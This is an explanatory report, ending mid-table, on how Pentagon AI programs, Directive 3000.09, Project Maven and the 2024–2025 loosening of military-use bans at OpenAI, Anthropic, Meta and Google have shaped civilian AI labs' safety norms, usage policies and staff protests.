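# How military AI and autonomy programs affect safety norms and staff at civilian AI labs

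## Military AI programs, civilian labs and what counts as a safety norm

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These labs grew by making civilian products such as chatbots and coding assistants, and several became known partly for their AI safety research. Armed forces have been buying from companies like these since 2018, and at a much faster pace since 2024. It is unclear whether these sales change how the labs limit harm from their own models, and in which direction. Most of the public evidence concerns one customer, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War).

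### What the Pentagon wants, and what it has bought

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials and commanders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He told them to build an "AI-first" force, give three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models, and deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Future purchases are to depend heavily on meeting that 30-day target. A lab that wants these contracts therefore has about a month between a model's release and its military use, which is little time for a separate round of testing.

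The work comes in three kinds, with very different risks. The least risky is office and intelligence software, which drafts, searches and summarises. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that ran at first on Google's Gemini model. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) lists writing documents and conducting research among its uses. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that, by the Pentagon's count, more than 1.3 million people had used it five months after the launch. Intelligence software is riskier than it sounds, because software that can summarise reports can also sift records on a country's own citizens. Domestic mass surveillance was one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to permit in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

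Decision support is a step closer to violence. The software might rank possible targets or draft a campaign plan, and a person then decides what to do. Agent Network, one of seven flagship projects in Hegseth's memo, is for AI agents that help run battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. How much the person's decision matters depends on how much time they have and whether they ever overrule the software.

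The last kind of work is control of weapons or drones, where software steers the machine, coordinates a swarm, or picks a target and attacks it. A weapon that picks and attacks a target without further human action is an autonomous weapon. Demand for this work is growing. Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that follow-up orders came exactly two months after the proposal.

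The boundaries between these categories are unclear. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would move much decision support into the weapons category. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The lack of an agreed definition matters for a lab that has promised not to work on them.

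Among the labs' military sales, GenAI.mil is office software, but the agreements the Pentagon signed on May 1, 2026 go further. They put AI from seven companies (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the open-model startup Reflection) on classified networks for what the Pentagon called "lawful operational use". That phrase could cover both summarising a report and ranking a target, so decision support is very probably in scope. Whether weapon control is in scope depends on contract terms that are mostly secret. The labs' known links to drones come from narrower projects, chiefly a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril and a Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms.

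### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on weapons that act by themselves is an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Ash Carter issued the first version in 2012 as deputy defense secretary. Under the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is semi-autonomous if it attacks only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. A missile fired at a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches for any tank of a certain type is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a specific group.

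Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. To that end, the military must test the weapon realistically, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request more input. Operators must have an interface they can understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and a clear way to switch its functions on and off. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

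The directive doesn't define "appropriate", ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, that last phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. The directive requires systems to be designed to allow for human judgment, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each strike. A commander who decides where and when to release a weapon, and against what class of target, may already have exercised all the judgment it calls for. President Trump went further in an April 2026 interview with *Time*, saying that humans would always make lethal decisions ("I wouldn't allow AI to do it"; repeated by Good Morning America, 2026), but the directive contains no such rule.

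Human Rights Watch (2023) regretted that the 2023 revision kept the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. There was a diplomatic reason to keep it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) pointed out that the wording had been a central part of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so any change would have been very significant.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, along with some defensive systems that fire on incoming threats under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber tools or any software that is not part of a weapon system. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted that it does not cover the CIA either, although the agency has used armed drones abroad.

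Outsiders cannot judge how much the review constrains weapons programs. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or those that did had received waivers. In 2026 DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon still disclosed little about which weapons the directive had been applied to.

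The gap in the directive that matters for the labs is that it does not cover software that is not a weapon, such as a chatbot that drafts orders. Software that ranks targets counts as semi-autonomous if it is part of a weapon and an operator still makes the choice. Much of what frontier labs sell is therefore subject only to softer rules, such as the six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon set out in 2021. The Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects about those tenets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that four of the ten reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions. The finding is slightly weaker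 because some of the projects were at an early stage.

On June 5, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered it to review the text every year after that. Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected in a letter to Hegseth, warning that a hasty rewrite could shorten testing and reduce human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The deadline was September 3. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued a new text, and the 2023 wording is the latest that is publicly known.

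### The January 2026 memo and "any lawful use"

A lab's usage policy is its published list of what customers may and may not do with its models. Until 2026, a lab could try to write these limits into a military contract. Hegseth tried to end that in a January memo. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and ordered the undersecretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by July 8, 2026).

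Defense One (2026) explained that, under the new term, a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, with no higher standard for machines. If a lab forbids the use of its model to select human targets but the law allows that use, the new term allows it too, and the lab's policy no longer applies. Directive 3000.09 offers limited help because it is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive.

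Under this arrangement, a change in the law is about the only limit a contractor could count on. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved such a change in its draft of the annual defense bill in June 2026. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would write the "human judgment" requirement and the review process into statute. It would make the requirement more specific by calling for human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and records of how it selected targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version was less substantial and deferred more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's language would become law.

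Trump's June memorandum added a technical counterpart to the contract term. National security agencies must now make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause most obviously covers a vendor's remote off switch. Read broadly, it could also cover a model's trained refusal of certain requests, though the memorandum does not explicitly address refusals.

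### Safety norms, safety culture and how to measure them

Safety norms are the written rules and everyday practices a lab uses to limit harm from its models. Safety culture is how far staff and managers act on safety concerns when doing so means losing money, time or favour. A lab can have strict written norms and a weak safety culture, and the difference shows only under pressure, such as firm demands from a large customer.

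The Pentagon also talks about safety, but means something different by it. Directive 3000.09 defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and expressly rules out achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. To a weapons tester, a system is working safely when it hits what its commander meant to hit, but a lab may regard the same strike as a harm that its model should have had no part in. People who disagree about whether military work raises or lowers "safety" are often using the word in these different senses.

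Four measures make the claims easier to check. The simplest is written limits, which are usage policies, contract terms and red lines (uses that a company says it will not permit whatever the customer offers). They carry dates, and anyone can compare an old version with a new one. Taken alone, they are weak evidence, because a lab can sign a contract that overrides its public policy without changing the policy itself.

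Model behaviour is harder to observe. It is usually measured by the refusal rate, the share of a given set of requests that a model declines. A lab may supply a military version that declines less often than the public one. Whether that version is less safe depends on which requests it no longer refuses and whether the lab kept other safeguards, such as filters and monitoring. Refusing to summarise a battlefield medical report, for example, does not make a model safer.

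The most direct evidence of a lab's culture comes from staff records, such as petitions, resignations, new hires and surveys of employees' opinions. A resignation over a weapons contract shows that someone took a norm seriously enough to give up a job over it, but it also leaves the lab with one fewer person to object next time.

Safety norms also cover who tests a model, on what tasks, and whether a bad result can delay its release. The armed forces have their own formal process, called test and evaluation, for finding out whether a system works and is safe enough to field. If military customers improve the labs, it will most likely be through testing, and only if the results or methods reach the people who train the models.

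### Three expectations

Close observers of military AI disagree about what to expect from it. Some expect military customers to raise standards, because a soldier's life may depend on the product. When the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said the change would help keep it in front on safety as well as on building and fielding new systems, according to the Department of Defense. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises "the most advanced, secure, and reliable AI systems". The June memorandum also tells agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, goals that closely resemble those of the labs' own safety researchers. But these promises concern military systems, and the claim that the benefit also reaches a lab's civilian models needs separate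 evidence.

Others expect the opposite, since a military customer also wants obedience, speed and secrecy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, titled its piece on the June memorandum *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) and dismissed the document's assurances on constitutional rights as "lip service". The best evidence for this view comes from Hegseth. In the January memo he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the labs' term for getting a model to do what people intend. He also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. This evidence shows what the military asks for, but not whether the labs give way.

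A third view is about authority more than effects. Its supporters believe that elected governments should decide when and how to use force, and that a company that writes its own limits into a weapons contract is taking a power nobody gave it. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) quotes a February 2026 post in which Hegseth made this argument, saying Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". No number of refusals or resignations could refute this view, because it concerns who has the right to choose. Its supporters can still favor strict rules and want Congress to pass the Senate committee's draft. But they would see a lab that drops a red line as correcting a mistake.

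### Why cause is hard to show

If a lab signs a military contract and then loosens its usage policy, the order of events doesn't show that the contract caused the change. There are only a handful of frontier labs, far too few for statistical analysis, and they did not take up military work at random. A lab whose managers already found the old limits too strict would be more likely both to seek the contract and to change the policy.

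Secrecy also makes military use of AI harder for outsiders to assess. Many contracts are redacted, and no outsider can see users' requests or a model's refusals on a classified network. Even the Government Accountability Office, with the authority of Congress behind it, reported on only ten of more than 300 projects, and it was examining the Pentagon, not the labs.

Labs also face other pressures at the same time. When Anthropic held out against "any lawful use" in February 2026, Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using its products, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day. Anthropic's Claude then overtook ChatGPT in mobile downloads for the first time. Managers at both companies had to consider the government, a rival and consumers at once, so it would be rash to attribute the outcome to any one of them. Hegseth's memo cannot be the reason OpenAI, Meta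 and Google loosened their limits on military use, because all three had done so by early 2025, most of a year before the memo.

Better evidence is occasionally available. A document may show that a customer asked for a particular change shortly before the lab made it, or an employee who resigns may explain why. The most useful evidence comes from cases where two labs faced the same demand in the same weeks and responded differently, as Anthropic and OpenAI did that February.

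## Project Maven and Google's 2018 pledge on weapons

Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon drone project in 2018 is the usual example of employees making an AI company limit its military work. It is one of the better documented cases because the staff letter and some of management's emails became public, but these documents support only part of the usual account.

### How a drone-video project reached Google

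Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, launched Project Maven in April 2017 because military analysts could not keep up with the video coming back from drones. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people staring at a screen all day and still missing a lot. Maven used computer vision, software that learns from labeled images to pick out objects in new ones. The project started with 38 classes of objects, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran it, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon.

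Cukor badly wanted to work with Google. He tried DeepMind, its best-known AI lab, which did not reply, and then Google Brain, another research group, also without success. Google Cloud, which sells computing services and was looking for customers, took the work, as Manson explained to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The deal therefore came through the sales side of the company, after its researchers had shown no interest. Cukor hoped for two products. One was a set of algorithms to recognize objects in drone video. The other was much closer to targeting. It was a map display, a kind of "Google Earth for war", on which an officer could click a white dot to get the coordinates of whatever the software had found.

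Maven's early software performed poorly. In a first trial in the Middle East in December 2017, it identified people, cars and buildings correctly about 60 percent of the time, and about 80 percent after a week of updates, UAS Vision reported. Special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. They later started using it again, but more than half of its detections were still wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Manson's book. Google may not have been responsible for these failures, since other companies also worked on Maven and Google's own timeline scheduled its main military testers to start only in June 2018.

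Google signed its Project Maven contract in September 2017, for 18 months, through ECS Federal, an intermediary in Virginia. The terms barred press releases unless both sides agreed. After the contract became public, Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that it was for "only" $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black of Google's defense sales team, who had written to colleagues that Google would get $15 million of a total $25 to $30 million. She added that, as the program grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year".

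The Intercept took that $250 million to be Google's expected revenue. Black could equally have meant the Pentagon's spending on the whole program, and later budgets fit that reading better. The Wikipedia article *Project Maven* gives total funding of $221 million in fiscal 2020 and a Pentagon request for $250 million the year after. Google probably stood to gain more from JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Black linked Maven directly to the Pentagon's move to the cloud, and called the fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless".

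### The protest

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, demanding that he cancel Maven and that he publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. By early April the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, according to a New York Times report carried by CNAS.

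Much of the letter's case was commercial. The signers warned that the contract would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (IT-Online, 2018). They anticipated the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing the same work, and replied that Google's motto ("Don't Be Evil") and its reach into billions of lives made the risk greater for Google. Management's assurances did not satisfy them either. They wrote that the assurances ruled out a narrow set of direct uses, but that the military could easily turn the technology to those uses once it had it.

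Google said the software "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". A spokesman also said that most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. But roughly 900 more signed over the next two months. The claim that the uses were non-offensive was also doubtful. The Intercept (2018) reported that the Pentagon had asked bidders to help it read drone footage so it could better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State, and Manson concluded that targeting had always been the intention, whatever officials said in public. Human review could also be rapid. Kraus repeats one officer's description of approving Maven's later suggestions as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

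*Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reports that about a dozen employees were resigning by mid-May, for reasons ranging from the ethics of the work to the company's lack of openness about it. More than 700 academics supported the employees in ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, which also asked Google not to put the personal data it collects to military use.

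On June 1 Greene told her division that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". By then more than 4,000 employees had signed the letter, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The letter had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google kept working on Maven until the contract expired in March 2019. Google did not promise to refuse other military AI work, and Greene's division was still pursuing JEDI.

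### What the AI Principles ruled out

Six days later Pichai published the AI Principles, which Google described as "concrete standards" and not theoretical concepts. Seven of them are aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. A separate list sets out applications that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed it);
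- weapons, and anything else whose principal purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- systems that collect information, or use it, for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

In the same document, Google promised to continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Fortune's report, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018), criticized the pledge as vague.

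It is unclear whether the list would have ruled out Maven. The software passes if its principal purpose is to label objects in video, but fails if its purpose is to help decide where bombs fall, because that "directly facilitates" injury. The surveillance clause is similarly ambiguous because it does not specify which norms count. Google itself would settle such questions, and it promised to consider, among other factors, whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom system. Google was more likely to approve a general-purpose tool, even if the customer was an army.

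### The pledge against autonomous weapons

In July 2018 DeepMind went further than its parent on lethal autonomous weapons by signing a public pledge not to take part in or support their development, manufacture, trade or use. The Future of Life Institute (2018), the think tank that organized the pledge, counted over 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals among the signers. DeepMind's three co-founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. Security Solutions Media lists Jeff Dean, a head of AI research at Google, among the individual signers.

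The pledge is firmer than the AI Principles, because it does not depend on weighing benefits against risks or on a technology's principal purpose. It is also much narrower, covering only autonomous weapons, on the ground that nobody should let a machine decide whether to take a life. Maven would not have broken it, because an analyst reviewed each image. The pledge also did not stop Google from selling DeepMind's work to armed forces for other purposes. By August 2024, Google Cloud had contracts to provide services that included DeepMind's AI to several governments and militaries, including those of the United States and Israel. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, according to Slashdot's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*.

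### How much the staff achieved

The evidence that the protest ended Google's part in Maven is unusually good. Greene, the executive responsible, told staff that Google would not choose to take on Maven now because the backlash had been "terrible for the company", according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). The protest probably also explains why the principles came out when they did and why they mention weapons at all, but it was not their only cause. Google had been putting together "a patchwork of policies" on such questions for years, as the Associated Press noted in CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

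Fear of bad publicity is a more convincing explanation than the usual one, that Google could not risk losing its engineers. A dozen resignations would not have hurt a company of its size, and executives had worried about publicity before any employee objected. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the contract was "red meat to the media" and urged them to protect the company's image for "Humanistic AI". The petition brought the damage she had predicted and also threatened recruitment. Such pressure works best on a company that stands out from its rivals. It was weaker in 2026, when Google employees protested against a classified Pentagon deal and lost, because several large competitors had signed similar contracts.

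The employees got a written safety norm, though it was looser than the one they had asked for. It is harder to say whether Google followed it. The company set up internal reviews, including a Responsible Innovation team, to judge legal and ethical concerns about its AI work. But Human Rights Watch (2018) cited a staff letter from August 2018 as evidence that some employees did not find the process meaningful or transparent. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the protest made Google wary of defense projects for some years. Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

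### What happened to Maven, and to organizing at Google

In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email that another technology company was taking over the Maven work and would run part of it on Google Cloud. He stressed that Google would supply only basic computing and not its AI services. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reported that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new company. This early decision under the new rules let Google keep supporting Maven indirectly.

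Google's algorithms also stayed in use after the contract ended. They supported Maven in Afghanistan until 2019, and the Maven team then kept using them while a different company maintained them. According to Kraus, that arrangement ended when Apple bought the company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work.

Microsoft and Amazon willingly filled the gap. For the map display, Cukor phoned Palantir, a data-analysis company whose business with the Pentagon seemed to be winding down. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, which every US combatant command now has and which the United States used in its 2026 war on Iran. Soon after the Google controversy, the Pentagon also began to exempt the project from reporters' freedom of information requests, and the project's budget is now classified. The timing suggests the Pentagon was reacting to the protest but doesn't prove it.

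Organizing inside Google became harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company "very much started to crack down on internal communication" and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. This is one former employee's account, and having resigned, she may not have seen all of it herself. Kowitt (2019) reported a related complaint from April 2019, when a group of other employees accused Google of a "culture of retaliation" against people who spoke up about discrimination, harassment and unethical decisions. Manson describes a gentler change across the industry, in which many companies put government work into separate units and told employees who objected that they could work elsewhere in the company. This lets employees avoid work they object to, but it also means that the people closest to the military work are those who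 don't mind it.

### The case against withdrawing

Some people who worked on Maven believe that Google's exit led to deaths. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a US drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven had no part in the strike, but a member of its team later wrote that the ten would have lived if nobody had delayed the effort to put AI on drone video. He blamed Google's resistance. His guess is not a very strong one, because the military had Google's algorithms in Afghanistan throughout the protest and for some time afterward. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people always say such tools will save lives and "don't really specify how".

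The worry about who would do the work instead has more merit. Kraus mentions a job applicant who said he wanted to join Maven "to reduce the non-American population". The team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered him the job. Nothing in the leaked emails suggests that Google was a useful influence on people like that, though a supplier with an ethics review and uneasy engineers might have been. Google's sales staff discussed how to control the publicity, and its engineers were already considering how to help the customer with "more challenging use-cases".

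Critics of the withdrawal also say it damaged trust. Manson calls the episode a continuing fault line between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon, and an official whose first-choice supplier left over a petition would have reason to want firmer terms next time. However, Google gave nine months' notice, finished the contract, and by Walker's account worked closely with the Pentagon on the handover.

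## How OpenAI, Meta and Google dropped their bans on military use

Google was the last of three companies to give up a published ban. Only Google and OpenAI deleted theirs, and OpenAI had deleted its broader ban thirteen months earlier. Meta kept its ban but set it aside for American users in November 2024. Anthropic began writing exceptions to its rules for selected government agencies in June 2024.

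### OpenAI, January 2024

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy removed the words "military and warfare". It told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept reported two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the update only as making the policy clearer and providing "more service-specific guidance".

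OpenAI's old ban covered armies' administrative work as well as targeting. The new policy let armed forces use ChatGPT for many tasks that didn't involve weapons or injury. In *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, Palazzolo suggested using it to write software and help analysts interpret data. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix confirmed that the remaining bans applied to armed forces too, but declined to tell The Intercept whether the rule against harm covered all military use.

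OpenAI first said it rewrote the rules to make them readable. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson then told Verdict that "it was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" before. This is a little hard to accept, because most people would call a project for a Pentagon agency military work. More likely, the old rule was clear enough and OpenAI no longer wanted to follow it. OpenAI may never have enforced the rule strictly. In 2023 it would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it, and by January 2024 US military personnel already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

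Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety. She had previously written a paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, said the change from "military" to "weapons" could let OpenAI support the systems around a weapon, including command and control, while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons.

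### Anthropic, June 2024

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on June 6, forbade designing or distributing weapons and ruled out "battlefield management applications". But one clause let the company loosen its restrictions by contract for "certain governmental customers" if it judged the safeguards adequate.

The first exceptions permitted "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, uncovering sabotage campaigns and warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. It also limited the exceptions to models at the second level of its own risk scale. Anthropic said it made the exceptions because government users have distinct missions and legal powers, and because Claude could help them serve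 the public. The clause on government contracts was still in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in 2026. Because of this clause, outsiders cannot tell from the public rules what a particular agency may do.

### Meta, November 2024

Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, so it sets limits on their use in a license. For Llama 3, Meta forbade uses connected with "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On November 4, 2024, Meta's president of global affairs announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that the company was opening Llama to US defense and national security agencies and their suppliers. He named fourteen partners, including Anduril, Palantir and the arms maker Lockheed Martin.

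Some of the work was far from combat, such as Oracle's use of Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents for technicians. Scale AI, a defense contractor that Meta had invested in, according to Fortune (2024), was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Lockheed Martin (2024) announced the same day that its engineers had built Llama into an in-house tool for processing large amounts of data. So at least some contractors had started work before the public heard of any exception.

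Meta had only made an exception to its ban, as Deccan Herald reported at the time. The ban appears again in Meta's 2025 license for Llama 4, so on paper other countries' armies still may not use the models, though the license is hard to enforce against an army that has already downloaded them. For American users, Clegg named no military use that remained off limits, and left it to governments to use AI ethically and within international law. His main argument was about China. He expected one open-source standard for AI to spread around the world, as Linux had, and wanted it to be American.

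### Google, February 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted its 2018 list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and replaced it with three "core tenets" of bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The new text no longer ruled out weapons, though it did not commit Google to building them. In the announcement, *Responsible AI*, Google promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". Its product terms still prohibited illegal uses.

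In the post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. They did not mention that Google had dropped the exclusions. Three Democratic senators complained about this omission in a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2025), and asked Pichai whether Google was already developing anything that could count as a weapon.

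No staff protest on the scale of 2018 followed any of the four changes. Google employees posted jokes on Memegen, an internal message board. One showed Pichai searching for "how to become weapons contractor?", and another asked "Are we the baddies?", according to a Business Insider report carried by Kastle FM. Tracy Pizzo Frey, a former Google Cloud employee who spent five years putting the original principles into practice there, wrote that "the last bastion is gone", VentureBeat reported.

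### Forbidding a use and weighing it

A reviewer with a list of forbidden uses only has to decide whether the customer's intended use is on it. If it is, the reviewer must reject it, however much good it might do. A test that weighs benefits against harms rules out no uses in advance, so the reviewer has to predict the effects of each one.

Suppose an air force asks a lab to adapt a model to read intelligence reports and rank buildings to bomb, with an officer approving each strike. OpenAI's 2023 policy would have prohibited this because the use is military. Under Google's 2018 list, a reviewer would have had to decide whether the tool's principal purpose was to "directly facilitate injury to people". Ranking buildings to bomb surely does that, even if an officer approves each strike. Even excellent evidence that the tool would spare civilians would have made no difference.

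Under Google's 2025 test, that evidence matters most. Suppose the air force carries out 100 strikes a year and ten of them kill civilians. The tool halves the error rate, which would reduce the ten to five if the number of strikes stayed the same. But it also speeds up the search for targets, so the air force now carries out 300 strikes, of which fifteen kill civilians. Whether the tool saves lives depends on how many strikes the air force chooses to make, which a lab is poorly placed to know. The reviewer must also put a value on winning the war and guess how often tired officers will overrule the ranking. Google also still considers whether a job needs custom work or only "general purpose, widely-available technology". The air force could improve its chances of approval, without changing which buildings it hits, by asking for ordinary access to Gemini and doing the adaptation itself.

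Lists of banned uses can be too broad or too vague. OpenAI's old ban made no distinction between choosing targets and protecting open-source software from hackers, and a phrase like "principal purpose" is open to dispute. Weighing benefits against risks can tell such cases apart, but the company doing the weighing also earns money from the work, and most of the facts come from the customer. An outsider who learns that a lab has built a weapon can say that it broke a rule against weapons, but could hardly show that it had misjudged the benefits, especially if the results are classified.

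OpenAI now combines the two methods. By late 2025, its *Usage Policies* (2025) barred national security uses "without our review and approval". The version in force since November 20, 2026 also prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use", but OpenAI may grant partners exceptions to its rules case by case. In July, after listening sessions with staff, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced separate principles that list uses the company will not support: mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including the use of force) without appropriate human judgment, and evasion of the law or of oversight.

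Everything else goes to a review that is supposed to build up "case law". The air force's request would probably go to this review, because OpenAI describes targeting as "not categorically disallowed" but subject to "heightened scrutiny". OpenAI has promised to share its precedents only within the company, whereas courts generally publish theirs.

### Did Google's principles change?

Ten days after the announcement, Hassabis told Axios in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that "our values and our intent has not changed". He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he added that some countries were building them. Later that year, in Perrigo's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), he insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh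 the risk of harm. But he said the world had changed, because it was more dangerous and capable models were now available to anyone. He wanted Google's custom work to go into fields such as cyber defense and biosecurity, where he thought the company had a moral duty to help.

Hassabis helped announce the removal of the prohibitions and then denied that the principles had changed. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026 over its classified Pentagon deal, wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that "both statements cannot be true".

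Turner is right about the old text, though it gives Hassabis some support. In its *AI Principles*, Google had already promised to go ahead where likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks", and warned that the list of exclusions "may evolve". But Google introduced that list with the words "in addition to the above objectives", so the ban on weapons applied even when someone thought the benefits were large enough to outweigh the risks. Hassabis may have meant that he personally would decide cases as he always had, which nobody outside Google can check.

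DeepMind's history is also awkward for him. Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of the lab barred any military or intelligence use of its technology, which left no room to weigh individual uses.

### Four explanations for the timing

| Date | Change in the rules | Defense work and politics |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI deletes "military and warfare" | OpenAI is already working with DARPA |
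| June 2024 | Anthropic allows foreign intelligence analysis for selected agencies | US intelligence agencies can buy Claude through Amazon |
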